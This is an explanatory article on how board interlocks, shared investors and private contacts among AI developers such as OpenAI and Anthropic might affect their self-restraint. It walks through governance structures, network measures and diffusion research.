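# How shared directors, shared investors and private meetings influence AI companies

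## What these ties are and who formally governs AI companies

A handful of companies train the most capable AI systems, and they compete for the same customers, researchers and computer chips. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI also build models. These rivals also have ties to one another. Some investors own shares in several of them, directors and staff move from one to the next, charitable funders have links to more than one, and their leaders meet in private. Sociologists, economists and lawyers have studied such ties between companies for about a century. In AI, the main question is whether a company with ties to its rivals holds back risky products more or less often than it would without them.

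### Boards and the ties between them

A board of directors has final authority over a corporation. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the board selects and oversees the leadership, especially the chief executive, and that those leaders hire and manage everyone else. A board therefore rarely shapes a product directly, but it can dismiss the leaders who do. Under the law of Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, directors owe the company a duty of care (to inform themselves before they decide) and a duty of loyalty (to put the company's interests ahead of their own). For instance, a director who owns part of a supplier should disclose this and not vote on that supplier's contract.

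OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, a legal form that requires directors to consider more than stockholders' financial interests. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which registered its shares for public sale, says the company's directors must balance those interests with the interests of people affected by the company's conduct and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026) points out that this legal structure requires directors to balance these considerations but doesn't prescribe an outcome. Two boards with the same duty could therefore weigh the same risk and decide differently.

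A board interlock arises when one person sits on the boards of two companies. If a director of a chip maker joined the board of an AI company, that director would hear both companies' plans and owe loyalty to each. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports an overlap of this kind within OpenAI's own structure, where many directors of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI also sit on the board of the commercial company.

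A board observer may attend meetings and see the board's papers but cannot vote. Paul Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026 and is an observer on OpenAI's commercial board. The lack of a vote may matter little for the spread of ideas, since an observer hears much of what a director hears.

Common ownership means that one investor holds shares in competing companies. Microsoft, for example, already owned a large stake in OpenAI when it bought Anthropic stock in November 2026. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) describes that private sale, in which Microsoft was one of seven companies that bought stock.

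### What makes a channel hidden

A corporation's charter sets who elects the directors and which shares carry votes. A channel of influence is hidden if it appears in no charter and outsiders see it only through filings, lawsuits and leaks. A hidden channel isn't necessarily improper or even secret. For example, two companies may both list the same director on their websites, but the websites won't show what the director hears at one company's meetings and repeats at the other's.

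Even formal power over a company can stay hidden for months. The first public account of a plan to give Anthropic's founders extra votes was a leak from two unnamed people, reported in August 2026 in The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. In early October the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, tried to work out from the charter who controlled the company. The charter referred to a voting agreement, and a separate agreement governed the trust that elects most of the board, but neither agreement was public. The voting agreement might have required the trust to choose directors in a particular way, but outsiders could not check. A public filing confirmed the founders' extra votes only on October 26.

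Each of these sources is also selective. Securities law decides what goes into a filing, a lawsuit reveals only the messages relevant to the dispute, and people who leak usually have a reason. A thin record may therefore mean that little passed between two companies, or that nobody had reason to write it down. Readers can also infer too much from a record. Zinner points out that Anthropic's suppliers have contractual rights over financing and rent, but that having those rights doesn't prove a supplier has used them to press for anything.

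### What counts as self-restraint

Companies describe themselves as careful whatever they do, so the word needs a definition that someone outside can apply. Self-restraint is a costly step to delay, limit or safeguard a product that the law does not require. To check a case, one needs an act with a date, some sign of what it cost, and the absence of a legal order behind it. Acts that would count include:

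- a release that a company puts off after its tests turn up a dangerous ability
- a training run that it pauses or starts late for the sake of safety
- a safeguard that it buys with money, computing power or lost business, such as a filter that also turns away some legitimate customers

A withdrawal on a regulator's orders fails the test. So does a delay for lack of chips, however responsible it looks from outside.

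A promise also fails this test until someone acts on it. Anthropic wrote in its first frontier safety policy (a company's published rules on which dangerous abilities in its models trigger which safeguards) that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the models' abilities outpaced the safeguards. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* points to the word "implicitly": a pause followed from the logic of the policy, but the company never explicitly promised one. Yet one critic recalled employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them like Ulysses tied to the mast.

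The founders' letter that accompanied Anthropic's share sale includes a promise and describes an act. The founders promise to keep open the option of moving more slowly than they could, even if that puts the company at a competitive disadvantage. They also cite their decision to keep a model from wide release at first because its cyber capabilities had advanced too far. That decision passes the test, though only the company's word supports the motive, and how much the company gave up is hard to estimate. The founders' pledge to keep advertising out of Claude is a borderline case. It gives up legal revenue, but it concerns the pressure to design the product for engagement and has little to do with how fast the company moves.

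### Who holds power at OpenAI

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation owns 26 percent of the company, which would not normally be enough to choose the board. But under a memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and California's attorney general, the Foundation has a separate right to appoint and remove all of the company's directors.

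Under the memorandum, the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee may also require changes to safety procedures or halt a model's release, even when the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. Normally, an internal advisory group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, or a person he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release.

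Its willingness to step in depends on how independent its members are of the business. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, considers the settlement stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants. But with so many people on both boards, Aprill said, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board, which partly addresses this concern. The arrangement may also change. An interviewee told Fortune (2026) that if the structure kept OpenAI from getting a good price for its shares, it would be no surprise if the company asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement.

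### Who holds power at Anthropic

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, at $83 each, and closed the offering on November 20 (Anthropic, 2026). According to its final prospectus, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects four of the seven directors. Shareholders elect the other three in a general vote, in which a single share belonging to the seven co-founders carries 50.1 percent of the votes. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) warns against adding the trust's and the founders' powers together, because the trust has a right to fill seats, while the founders have a majority on everything that goes to shareholders generally.

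| Share class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of seven directors | None |
| F (one share) | The co-founders' company, Founder LLC | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| A | The public, founders and other shareholders | The remaining 49.9% | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, unless the law requires one | Same as class A |
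| E | Employees other than the founders | A few narrow matters | None |

Public investors thus bought a claim on profits and very little else. Anthropic warned them that class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. Unlike the trust, founder control is fairly common in the industry. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites figures showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock.

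If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote the founders' share, its votes split in the same proportions as the class A votes. The share lapses once Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days. The board will then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, so that no single election can replace the whole board. The Reuters story in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that companies once favoured this defence against hostile takeovers.

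The business partners' class N shares give them an economic stake but no votes. After the offering, Amazon held 14.6 percent of Anthropic's stock and Google held 13.4 percent, not counting extra shares bought by the underwriters, which slightly diluted both stakes. If a partner sells to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares generally convert to class A and gain a vote. The listing also ended the right of voting preferred stockholders to elect one director of their own. The general vote, which the founders control, now fills that seat.

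The trust has five seats for trustees, one of which was vacant at the time of the prospectus. Sitting trustees choose new ones by majority vote for one-year terms, renewable without limit, but must first notify the board's nominating committee. That committee need not be independent, because the trust's hold over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules. Its members include Daniela Amodei, a co-founder and the company's president. The founders also helped pick the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, called the design "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

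The trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They act through their choice of directors, so their influence depends on filling the seats they control. In early October, when loops examined the board, one of the trust's four seats had been empty since May. The trust had therefore elected only three of the six sitting directors, one short of a majority, and under the charter of the time the chief executive could break a tie. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. The trustees' backgrounds in central banking, global health, national security and physics partly support this.

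Stockholders can also overrule the trust. In the original design, described in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), a large enough majority of them could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, and the required majority rose over time as the technology grew more powerful. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (2026) calls this a "kill switch" and offers a reason for having one. A trust that nobody can remove might harm investors and achieve the opposite of its mission, as the paper says happened at the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, where guardians had the power to override investors.

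The override was hard to find in the company's public documents. When loops read the charter in October, it contained no override. The trust's share could be converted into ordinary stock only with the trust's consent, so any way to convert it without that consent had to be in the unpublished trust agreement. Mowshowitz concluded from the S-1 filed later that month that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. If that is right, founders and employees can now overrule the trust without other stockholders, whereas the 2023 design gave that power to stockholders at large.

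Anthropic also has no clear counterpart to the OpenAI committee's power to stop a release. Its board has a safety and risk committee, but Frazier could not recall the prospectus explicitly requiring that decisions on dangerous models go to the board. The surest way to halt a model at Anthropic is for the trustees to act through the directors they elect, who can replace the chief executive.

### The other companies

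Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, where co-founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a majority of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta through the same kind of shares. Microsoft has one vote per share and no controlling owner; its largest holders are fund managers such as Vanguard and BlackRock. xAI has been part of SpaceX since February 2026, and Elon Musk controls most of SpaceX's votes.

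### Caution or haste

Except at Microsoft, very few people hold formal power over these companies. At Anthropic, seven founders and four sitting trustees choose the entire board, and Meta and SpaceX each have one man who can decide a shareholder vote. These few people can ignore an investor who has no votes, but someone they listen to, such as a fellow director, a former colleague or a rival at a private dinner, may achieve more in a conversation than thousands of shareholders could at an annual meeting.

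Such ties might be expected to spread caution. A director who has seen one company install a safeguard can recommend it at another, and an investor in several companies has reason to fear an accident that would damage them all. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as saying that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators even if other companies don't, but will slow down in other ways only if the whole industry does. A company in that position needs to know what its rivals intend, and ties could reassure it.

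These ties might instead make companies rush. A shared director can bring news that a competitor is months ahead, and a shared investor may want every company in the portfolio to grow faster. Mowshowitz also finds a claim in the filing that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI. A company that believes this has a reason to hurry when it hears of a rival's progress.

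To tell whether a tie encourages or discourages restraint, one has to check whether costly acts of restraint became more or less common after it formed, compared with similar companies without the tie. The tie may also have no effect. Cautious people tend to seek each other out, and so do people in a hurry, so two companies can behave alike because their leaders already agreed before the companies shared a director.

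## How the ties are mapped and counted

Researchers have to establish which ties exist before they can test whether those ties make AI companies more careful or more hasty. The standard method for boards is to collect lists of directors, arrange them in a table, and turn the table into a network in which each point, or node, is a company and each line is a shared director. Sancheti, Karlapalem and Vemuri (2026) used networks of this kind in *Who Sits Where?* to study more than 50,000 directors and 85,000 companies in India. The arithmetic is the same for three companies, and a reader can check it by hand.

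### From seats to a network

In early 2023 Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and a partner at the venture capital firm Greylock, sat on the boards of Microsoft and OpenAI, and allegedly on that of Inflection AI, a start-up that made a chatbot called Pi. He joined Microsoft's board in March 2017 (Fortune, 2017) and was one of the company's 12 nominees for director at its 2022 annual meeting. He co-founded Inflection in 2022, but the evidence that he sat on its board is thinner. It comes from a complaint by Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI. Law360's *Feds Back Musk's Microsoft-OpenAI Board Overlap Concerns* summarises the allegation that Hoffman served on all three boards at once. On March 4, 2023, Malay Mail (2023) reported that he was leaving OpenAI's board. If the allegation is correct, the three seats overlapped from some point in 2022 until March 2023.

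The method starts with a table that has a row for each person and a column for each company. A cell contains a 1 if the person sits on the company's board and a 0 if not. The table here includes only five people to keep it small, and it counts a chief executive as a member of his own company's board.

| | Microsoft | OpenAI | Inflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reid Hoffman | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Satya Nadella | 1 | 0 | 0 |
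| Sam Altman | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Adam D'Angelo | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mustafa Suleyman | 0 | 0 | 1 |

This table is a matrix, X. Its transpose, Xᵀ, is the same table with companies in rows and people in columns. Multiplying Xᵀ by X produces a new table with companies in both the rows and the columns. The cell for Microsoft and OpenAI is the sum, over all the people, of each person's mark at Microsoft times their mark at OpenAI. In symbols, the cell for companies i and j is Σₚ XₚᵢXₚⱼ, where p runs over the people. A person adds 1 to the sum if they have a seat at both companies and 0 otherwise. Only Hoffman has a seat at both Microsoft and OpenAI, so their cell is 1.

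| | Microsoft | OpenAI | Inflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Inflection | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Each cell on the diagonal compares a company with itself, so it counts that company's directors in the sample. With complete boards, the diagonal would show 12 for Microsoft and 9 for OpenAI. Semafor's *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI’s board* (2023) gives the OpenAI figure, which is for the period before Hoffman left. The other cells show the ties, counted as the number of directors two companies share. Each pair of companies shares one director, so the network is a triangle.

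If Hoffman's row is deleted, every cell off the diagonal falls to 0 and the three companies are no longer connected. Sancheti and colleagues call someone a "star director" if their death or retirement would break up a network in this way. Hoffman actually gave up only his OpenAI seat, which removes OpenAI's ties to Microsoft and Inflection but leaves the tie between those two companies.

The website that Sancheti and colleagues searched lists past posts alongside current ones. Unless a researcher checks when each post began and ended, a person who left one board before joining another will look like an interlock, even though they never sat on both at once. Sancheti and colleagues also started from one company or director and followed the links outward, which can never reach a company that shares no directors with the rest. Their figure of 58.6 percent for directors holding two or more posts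 is therefore probably too high for Indian directors in general.

### Degree and betweenness

Two measures describe a company's position in such a network. Degree is the number of other companies to which it has a direct tie. Every company in the triangle has a degree of 2, so degree does not distinguish them. D'Angelo, an OpenAI director, was also chief executive of Quora, which offers Poe, a product for using various companies' chatbots. Adding Quora as a fourth company gives OpenAI a third tie.

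Betweenness measures how often a company lies on the shortest route between two others. For each pair of other companies, one works out what fraction of the shortest routes between them pass through the company in question, then adds up the fractions. The shortest routes from Microsoft to Quora and from Inflection to Quora both run through OpenAI, while Microsoft and Inflection have a direct tie. OpenAI's betweenness is therefore 2, out of a possible 3, and the others score 0.

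| Company | Degree before March 2023 | Betweenness before | Degree after Hoffman left OpenAI | Betweenness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Microsoft | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Inflection | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Quora | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

One resignation splits the network into two pairs, Microsoft with Inflection and OpenAI with Quora. A company with a high degree can get news directly from many others, while one with high betweenness might relay news between companies that have no tie of their own. But such a relay takes several steps. For a safety practice to travel from Microsoft to Quora, Hoffman would have to bring it up at OpenAI, and D'Angelo would have to take it back to Quora.

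The company network also doesn't show how much depended on Hoffman, because his three seats appear as three separate ties. Adding the five people back as nodes alongside the four companies makes Hoffman the most central node. He lies between 20 of the 28 pairs of other nodes, while OpenAI lies between 17.

### Ties through an investment firm

An investor-level interlock requires two people from the same firm on two different boards. According to Turing Post, Hoffman had been a Greylock partner since 2009, and Greylock announced Suleyman, Inflection's chief executive, as a new partner in January 2022. If Suleyman was still a partner in early 2023, Greylock had him at Inflection and Hoffman at both OpenAI and Microsoft. In that case, Inflection had both an individual and an investor-level tie to each of the other two companies. Microsoft and OpenAI shared only Hoffman, so their tie was only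 individual.

The two counts would differ if Hoffman had left Inflection's board instead of OpenAI's. A count of shared directors would show no tie between Inflection and the other two. A count that included investment firms would still connect Inflection to both through Greylock, whose two partners could talk at the office.

Owning shares in a company is not enough to create an investor-level interlock. *AI is exposing awkward ties on Meta and Microsoft boards* (Meyer, 2023) points out that Marc Andreessen sat on Meta's board while his venture firm had invested in OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. That counts as an interlock only if one of his colleagues also had a board seat at OpenAI or Mistral.

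Mapping the ties also requires deciding which companies to treat as competitors. Hoffman was also on the board of Tome, a Greylock-backed start-up whose presentation software competed with Microsoft's PowerPoint. Tome was also paying for OpenAI's tools. Hoffman therefore tied Tome to a rival, Microsoft, and to a supplier, OpenAI, but the matrix records both ties as a 1.

### How common interlocks are

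Earlier studies of the United States covered only publicly traded companies, and most treated companies in the same industry as competitors. That is a rough guide, because a maker of sinks and a maker of toilets are both in plumbing supplies but don't necessarily compete. *Anticompetitive Directors* (Miles, Lemley and Van Loo, 2025) extended the count to private companies, using data from PitchBook, a firm that sells information about companies to investors. The data covered 75,028 companies with an office in North America and the outside jobs of their directors.

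PitchBook also lists each company's competitors. Its staff research some of these, and others come from another data company or from search engines, which suggest rivals when someone types "Uber vs." in the search box. Miles and colleagues treated two companies as competitors if either appeared on the other's list. They reasoned that a start-up may see Google as its main rival even if Google is unaware of the start-up.

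Across all 75,028 companies, 3.1 percent shared a director with a competitor and 3.9 percent had an investor-level interlock with one. But PitchBook listed only 3.5 directors per company on average, whereas the average publicly traded company has nearly 11. Interlocks can be missed when directors are missing from the data, so the main results come from the 21,294 companies with at least five listed directors.

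| Companies with at least five known directors | Individual interlock | Investor-level interlock | Either kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| All industries | 8.1% | 9.9% | 13.4% |
| Information technology | 9.5% | 13.7% | 16.9% |
| Software only | 10.5% | 15.6% | 18.9% |
| Semiconductors only | 12.8% | 11.8% | 20.2% |
| Pharmaceuticals and biotechnology | 18.2% | 24.6% | 30.1% |

The first two columns add up to more than the third because some companies have both kinds. The 8.1 percent represents 1,730 companies. *Overlapping Directors as a Competition Problem*, a shorter summary by two of the same scholars, Lemley and Van Loo, pairs that percentage with 2,309, but that is the count for the full set of 75,028.

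Among companies with no revenue yet, 23.2 percent had an interlock of some kind, compared with 12.8 percent of those with revenue. Many AI start-ups spend a long time without revenue, and they decide what to build during that period.

About 65 percent of the shared directors were leaders of private equity, venture capital or other investment funds. In 36 percent of the 1,777 individual interlocks, the director worked for an investor with money in both companies, and in another 9 percent for an investor with money in one of them. In 23 percent the director's employer was an investor with money in neither, and in the remaining third the director did not work for an investor. The article's introduction describes the 65 percent as leaders of funds that invest in the companies on whose boards they sit, but this breakdown supports that for a smaller share. The financial link was stronger for investor-level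 interlocks, where the firm had invested in both companies in 57 percent of cases.

In about two thirds of the cases where Miles and colleagues had a complete history, the fund invested before its employee joined the company's board or on the same day. In another quarter, it invested afterwards, typically about six months later. Many of these ties therefore come with a financing deal, and a company that needs capital may not have chosen the tie for its own sake.

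The scholars call their figures a minimum because unknown directors can only hide interlocks, but other choices push the figures up. PitchBook's board lists include advisers and observers, who have no vote. Two companies count as rivals if just one list identifies them as such, which is a loose standard. A few of the interlocks are between a parent company and its own subsidiary, although leaving out majority-owned subsidiaries lowered the overall rate only from 13.4 to 12.9 percent. Companies with well-documented boards may also differ from the rest, so the 13.4 percent rate is a good estimate for them but a less reliable one for the whole economy.

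None of these rates is specific to the leading AI developers, which are too few for a percentage to mean much. But the software figure suggests that an interlock between two AI companies would be fairly ordinary in their industry.

### A map of the AI industry

For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) built a network that links organisations by investments, partnerships, sales of chips or computing power, and other relationships. They started from 36 model developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. For each developer and each month since November 2022, they ran Google searches for words such as "partnership" and "investment". A language model then read the pages and extracted each pair of organisations, the type of relationship, its direction and whether it was established or only proposed.

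The researchers found about 9,700 organisations and people in more than 13,000 documents. They removed individuals, rarely mentioned names, and unclear or ended relationships, and merged duplicates, which left 4,520 organisations and 37,472 ties. They checked a random sample of 50 relationships against the original pages. Forty-five were fully correct, one had the wrong status, and the sources for the other four were no longer available.

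In the first half of 2026, Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI had the most investment ties. Mistral, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon were also in the top ten. Across the whole period and all the main kinds of relationship, Google ranked first in both degree and betweenness. Cen and colleagues scale both measures from 0 to 1.

| Organisation | Degree | Betweenness |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 1,345 | 0.163 |
| Nvidia | 1,163 | 0.120 |
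| Microsoft | 1,031 | 0.115 |
| OpenAI | 981 | 0.086 |
| Anthropic | 771 | 0.071 |
| Amazon | 522 | 0.040 |
| Meta | 488 | 0.029 |
| Snowflake | 481 | 0.050 |

Snowflake, a data storage company, has fewer ties than Amazon or Meta but scores higher on betweenness, so more of its ties connect organisations that are otherwise far apart. The score may just reflect good publicity, since Snowflake's own website supplied 197 of the pages the researchers collected, more than Anthropic's.

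The starting list strongly affects these rankings. The 15 organisations with the most ties and the top ten hubs for capital were all among the 36 that the researchers had searched for by name. The top ten capital hubs included Contextual AI and Reka AI, two small start-ups that received the same searches as Microsoft. The map is good evidence that money flows heavily around the leading developers, but poor evidence that an investor or supplier outside the list matters less.

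A line also doesn't show how much money is involved. Cen and colleagues found 31 documents from February 2026 alone about Nvidia's investment in OpenAI. One described a letter of intent for up to $100 billion and another a deal of roughly $20 billion. Repeated coverage adds weight to a tie, because the researchers counted a relationship once for every month in which a document mentioned it. Microsoft and OpenAI have an investment tie in each of 48 months, which reflects steady reporting on one relationship rather than 48 investments.

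The map traces indirect ties better than any list of deals. For instance, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company. G42 helped found the investment firm MGX, which invested in OpenAI. The researchers also used an algorithm that groups organisations with many ties in common. It put OpenAI and Microsoft in one group and Anthropic and Amazon in another, but 55 percent of all ties ran between groups, so the AI industry's rival camps do a great deal of business with each other.

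### Private deals, people and informal contact

Both studies depend on written records. Cen and colleagues used only public documents so that others could check their work, which excluded paywalled articles and databases such as PitchBook. Their map therefore misses investments that neither side announces. Press releases inflate the count, because companies like to announce partnerships that later amount to little. About 80 percent of the ties are each supported by only one document.

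Leaving out people has a larger effect for AI governance. Cen and colleagues kept individuals in the data they released but removed them before analysing the network. Hoffman's departure from OpenAI would not change such a map, because Microsoft's investment still links the two companies. The map would also omit a researcher who moved from one developer to another, or a donor who funded the founders of both.

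Neither method records informal contact. A 0 in the matrix means that two companies share no directors, but their chief executives may still talk every week. Hoffman could have called Altman at any time after March 2023, when the cell for Microsoft and OpenAI fell to 0.

A 1 also does not mean that anything passed between two companies. Hoffman told people he had helped create Inflection largely for Suleyman's benefit, according to Semafor, so his seat there may have involved much less than his seat at Microsoft. Meyer reports that Altman wrote in November 2023 that D'Angelo recused himself from OpenAI's discussions when appropriate, and a director who leaves the room doesn't hear information he could pass on. Miles and colleagues suspect that shared directors weaken competition, but write that their data cannot show investors instructing directors to weaken it or directors acting on such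 instructions.

Self-restraint is harder still to find on these maps, because a line joins two organisations and a delayed release usually involves only one.

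## How practices spread from one board to another

A map of shared directors shows how a practice could spread from one company to another. Researchers test whether it did by recording when each company adopted the practice and checking whether companies with ties to earlier adopters did so sooner than the rest. Sociologists call this kind of spread "diffusion" and have studied it mostly among large listed companies in the United States.

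Bill Campbell, who mentored many Silicon Valley executives, sat on the boards of both Intuit and Apple. Intuit paid its first cash dividend in late 2011, and a few quarters later Apple resumed dividends after a gap of 17 years. In *Shared Directors, Shared Decisions*, Shi (2025) cites Campbell as a director who may have carried a decision from one board to another. Apple might also have resumed its dividend without him, and much of the research tries to rule out explanations that don't involve the shared director.

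### What a shared director can carry

A director who has seen one board make a decision can tell the next board what it cost, how investors reacted and what went wrong. They can also give practical advice, such as which lawyers to hire. If the other directors know about a practice but doubt that it is respectable, a colleague who voted for it elsewhere can sometimes reassure them. Once most of the companies they know have adopted the practice, directors may feel pressure to conform, because a board that hasn't adopted it has to explain why.

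Board meetings suit this kind of exchange. Directors meet face to face, often for a whole day every month or two (Chu and Davis, 2016, *Who Killed the Inner Circle?*). Two companies that share a director therefore have regular contact in both directions.

If shared directors mainly pass on information about a practice, the first director a board shares with a company that has adopted it should have a large effect on whether the board adopts it too. The fifth should have very little effect, because that director has little new to tell. If shared directors mainly provide reassurance or pressure, each additional one should continue to have an effect.

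### Takeover defences, acquisitions and backdated options

A poison pill lets existing shareholders buy new stock cheaply once a hostile bidder owns more than a set share of the company, which makes a takeover very expensive. In 1991 Gerald Davis published a study of how pills spread through the Fortune 500 between 1984 and 1989. Chu and Davis report that the number of ties to earlier adopters predicted adoption better than any other factor in the study. One such tie raised a company's rate of adoption by about 60 percent, and three more than doubled it. The rate peaked at six ties, at about 2.5 times the rate for a company with none. The first tie had the largest effect, as one would expect if information mattered most, but later ties also raised the rate.

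Companies announced their poison pills, so boards could learn about them without a shared director. A shared director could also explain why a reputable board had chosen a takeover defence that many investors disliked.

Davis and Henrich Greve (1997) compared poison pills with golden parachutes, which are large payments to executives who lose their jobs after a takeover. Pills spread quickly through shared directors, while parachutes spread slowly, and companies tended to adopt them when others in the same metropolitan area had done so. Davis and Greve explained the difference partly by how legitimate each practice looked to the people deciding on it. A board could defend a pill as protection against a low bid, but a parachute looked more like a gift to the executives, so boards relied more on what was accepted locally. Pills also spread faster because shared directors connected large companies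 across the country more densely than geography did.

Pamela Haunschild (1993) studied a more expensive decision, buying another company. She followed 327 companies from 1981 to 1990 and found that they imitated the acquisitions of companies their managers were tied to through directorships. This suggests that costly decisions can spread too, although many executives already want to run a larger company and may need little persuading.

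John Bizjak, Michael Lemmon and Ryan Whitby (2009) studied the backdating of stock options. An option lets an employee buy shares at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day of the grant. Some companies looked back for a day when the price had been low and recorded that as the grant date, which made the options more valuable and concealed part of their cost. A company was more likely to start backdating if one of its directors also sat on the board of a company known to have backdated. The increase was about a third of the average likelihood in the sample, so if the average were 9%, a shared director would add about three percentage points.

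Misconduct therefore spreads the same way as good practice. It may depend more on personal ties, since a company can copy a poison pill from a public filing but has to learn about a secret practice from someone who knows about it.

Minor practices also spread this way. Van Bekkum and Zhang, in *How do trends in executive compensation spread?*, traced guidelines that require executives to own a minimum amount of their company's stock. Directors brought the guidelines from boards they had joined earlier. The guidelines became common but seem to have had little economic effect.

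### A small model of adoption

Davis's idea fits into a short formula. Let pᵢ(t) be the chance that company i adopts a practice in quarter t, provided it has not done so already:

pᵢ(t) = a + b × Aᵢ(t − 1)

Aᵢ(t − 1) is the number of companies tied to company i that had adopted the practice by the end of the previous quarter. The constant a is the chance of adopting without any such tie, and b is the amount each tie adds to that chance. If a is 5 percent and b is 3 percentage points, one tie raises the chance from 5 to 8 percent, which matches Davis's 60 percent increase.

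Among the four companies from early 2023, for example, OpenAI had ties to Microsoft, Quora and, allegedly, Inflection. Microsoft also had a tie to Inflection. Suppose Microsoft had adopted a new safeguard.

| Chance of adopting next quarter | Only Microsoft has adopted | Microsoft and OpenAI have adopted | Only Microsoft has adopted, and Hoffman has left OpenAI's board |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8% | Already adopted | 5% |
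| Inflection | 8% | 11% | 8% |
| Quora | 5% | 8% | 5% |

If no other company adopts the practice in the meantime, OpenAI has a 28 percent chance of adopting it within a year with the tie to Microsoft (1 − 0.92⁴) and a 19 percent chance without it (1 − 0.95⁴). Within five years, the chances are 81 percent with the tie and 64 percent without it. The tie speeds up adoption, but in most cases the company would eventually have adopted the practice anyway.

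Influence also fades quickly with distance. Quora has no direct tie to Microsoft, so Microsoft can affect it only if OpenAI adopts first, which has an 8 percent chance of happening in the first quarter. Quora's chance of adopting in the second quarter is therefore 0.92 × 5 + 0.08 × 8, or 5.24 percent, barely higher than if Microsoft had never adopted.

The model treats every tie as equally powerful, whereas Davis found that later ties added less. Chu and Davis use his coefficients in a formula that makes the chance of adopting proportional to

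e^(0.2094 ln(I + 1) + 0.643 ln(A + 1) − 0.1689 ln(A² + 1))

where I is the number of companies with which a company shares directors and A is the number of those that have adopted. If I stays the same, one adopter raises the chance by 39 percent, three by 65 percent and six by 90 percent. These increases are smaller than the ones the article gives in words, and the printed formula keeps rising beyond six adopters instead of peaking there. It is therefore a better guide to how the effect of each further tie shrinks than to its exact size.

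### Why the estimates can mislead

Companies with ties may behave alike even if they don't influence each other. One reason is homophily, the tendency of similar people or companies to form ties, which can have a large effect. Suppose that ties have no influence, and that half of all companies are cautious, with a 10 percent chance of adopting a safeguard in any quarter. The other half are in a hurry and have a 2 percent chance. Every company has one tie, always to a company of its own kind.

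After a year, about three quarters of the remaining non-adopters whose partner has adopted are cautious companies, while most of those whose partner has not adopted are in a hurry. In the next three months, 8.1 percent of the non-adopters with an adopting partner will adopt, compared with 4.7 percent of the others. A researcher who could not tell cautious companies from those in a hurry would conclude that a tie to an adopter raises the adoption rate by 72 percent, although the true effect in this example is zero. Davis found a smaller effect for poison pills.

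Researchers can adjust for traits they can measure, such as a company's size or who owns it, but databases rarely record a chief executive's attitude to risk.

Shared shocks also make it look as if boards copied a practice from one another. The takeover wave of the 1980s threatened many companies at once. When Delaware's supreme court upheld the poison pill in 1985, lawyers across the country had the same reason to recommend it. Companies in the same industry are more likely both to share directors and to face the same shocks.

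A company may also choose a director because it already plans to change. A board that plans to start paying dividends might recruit someone from a company that pays them. The director would then join before the first dividend, so the order of events would be the same as if the director had suggested paying it.

Foroughi reports in *Essays in Hedge Fund Activism Networks and Corporate Governance* that companies in the same network of shared directors tend to have similar governance. Influence between boards, the tendency of similar companies to share directors, shared shocks and deliberate recruitment would all produce that pattern.

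### Mizruchi and the sceptics

*Interlocking Directorates*, an early review of research on shared directors, describes the findings as weak and inconsistent. By the time Mizruchi (1996) reviewed the field in *What Do Interlocks Do?*, it had become more prominent and attracted more criticism. Critics kept asking what Mizruchi called the "so what?" question, because a researcher could map shared directors without showing that they changed any company's behavior.

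Mizruchi examined why companies share directors as well as the effects of sharing them. Companies may do so to collude, to monitor a borrower or to gain prestige, or a director may simply want another well-paid seat. A tie formed for one of these reasons does not necessarily spread practices between boards. Researchers had also found that when a tie ended by accident, because a director died or retired, the companies often did not restore it, so many ties seem to have been by-products of one person's career.

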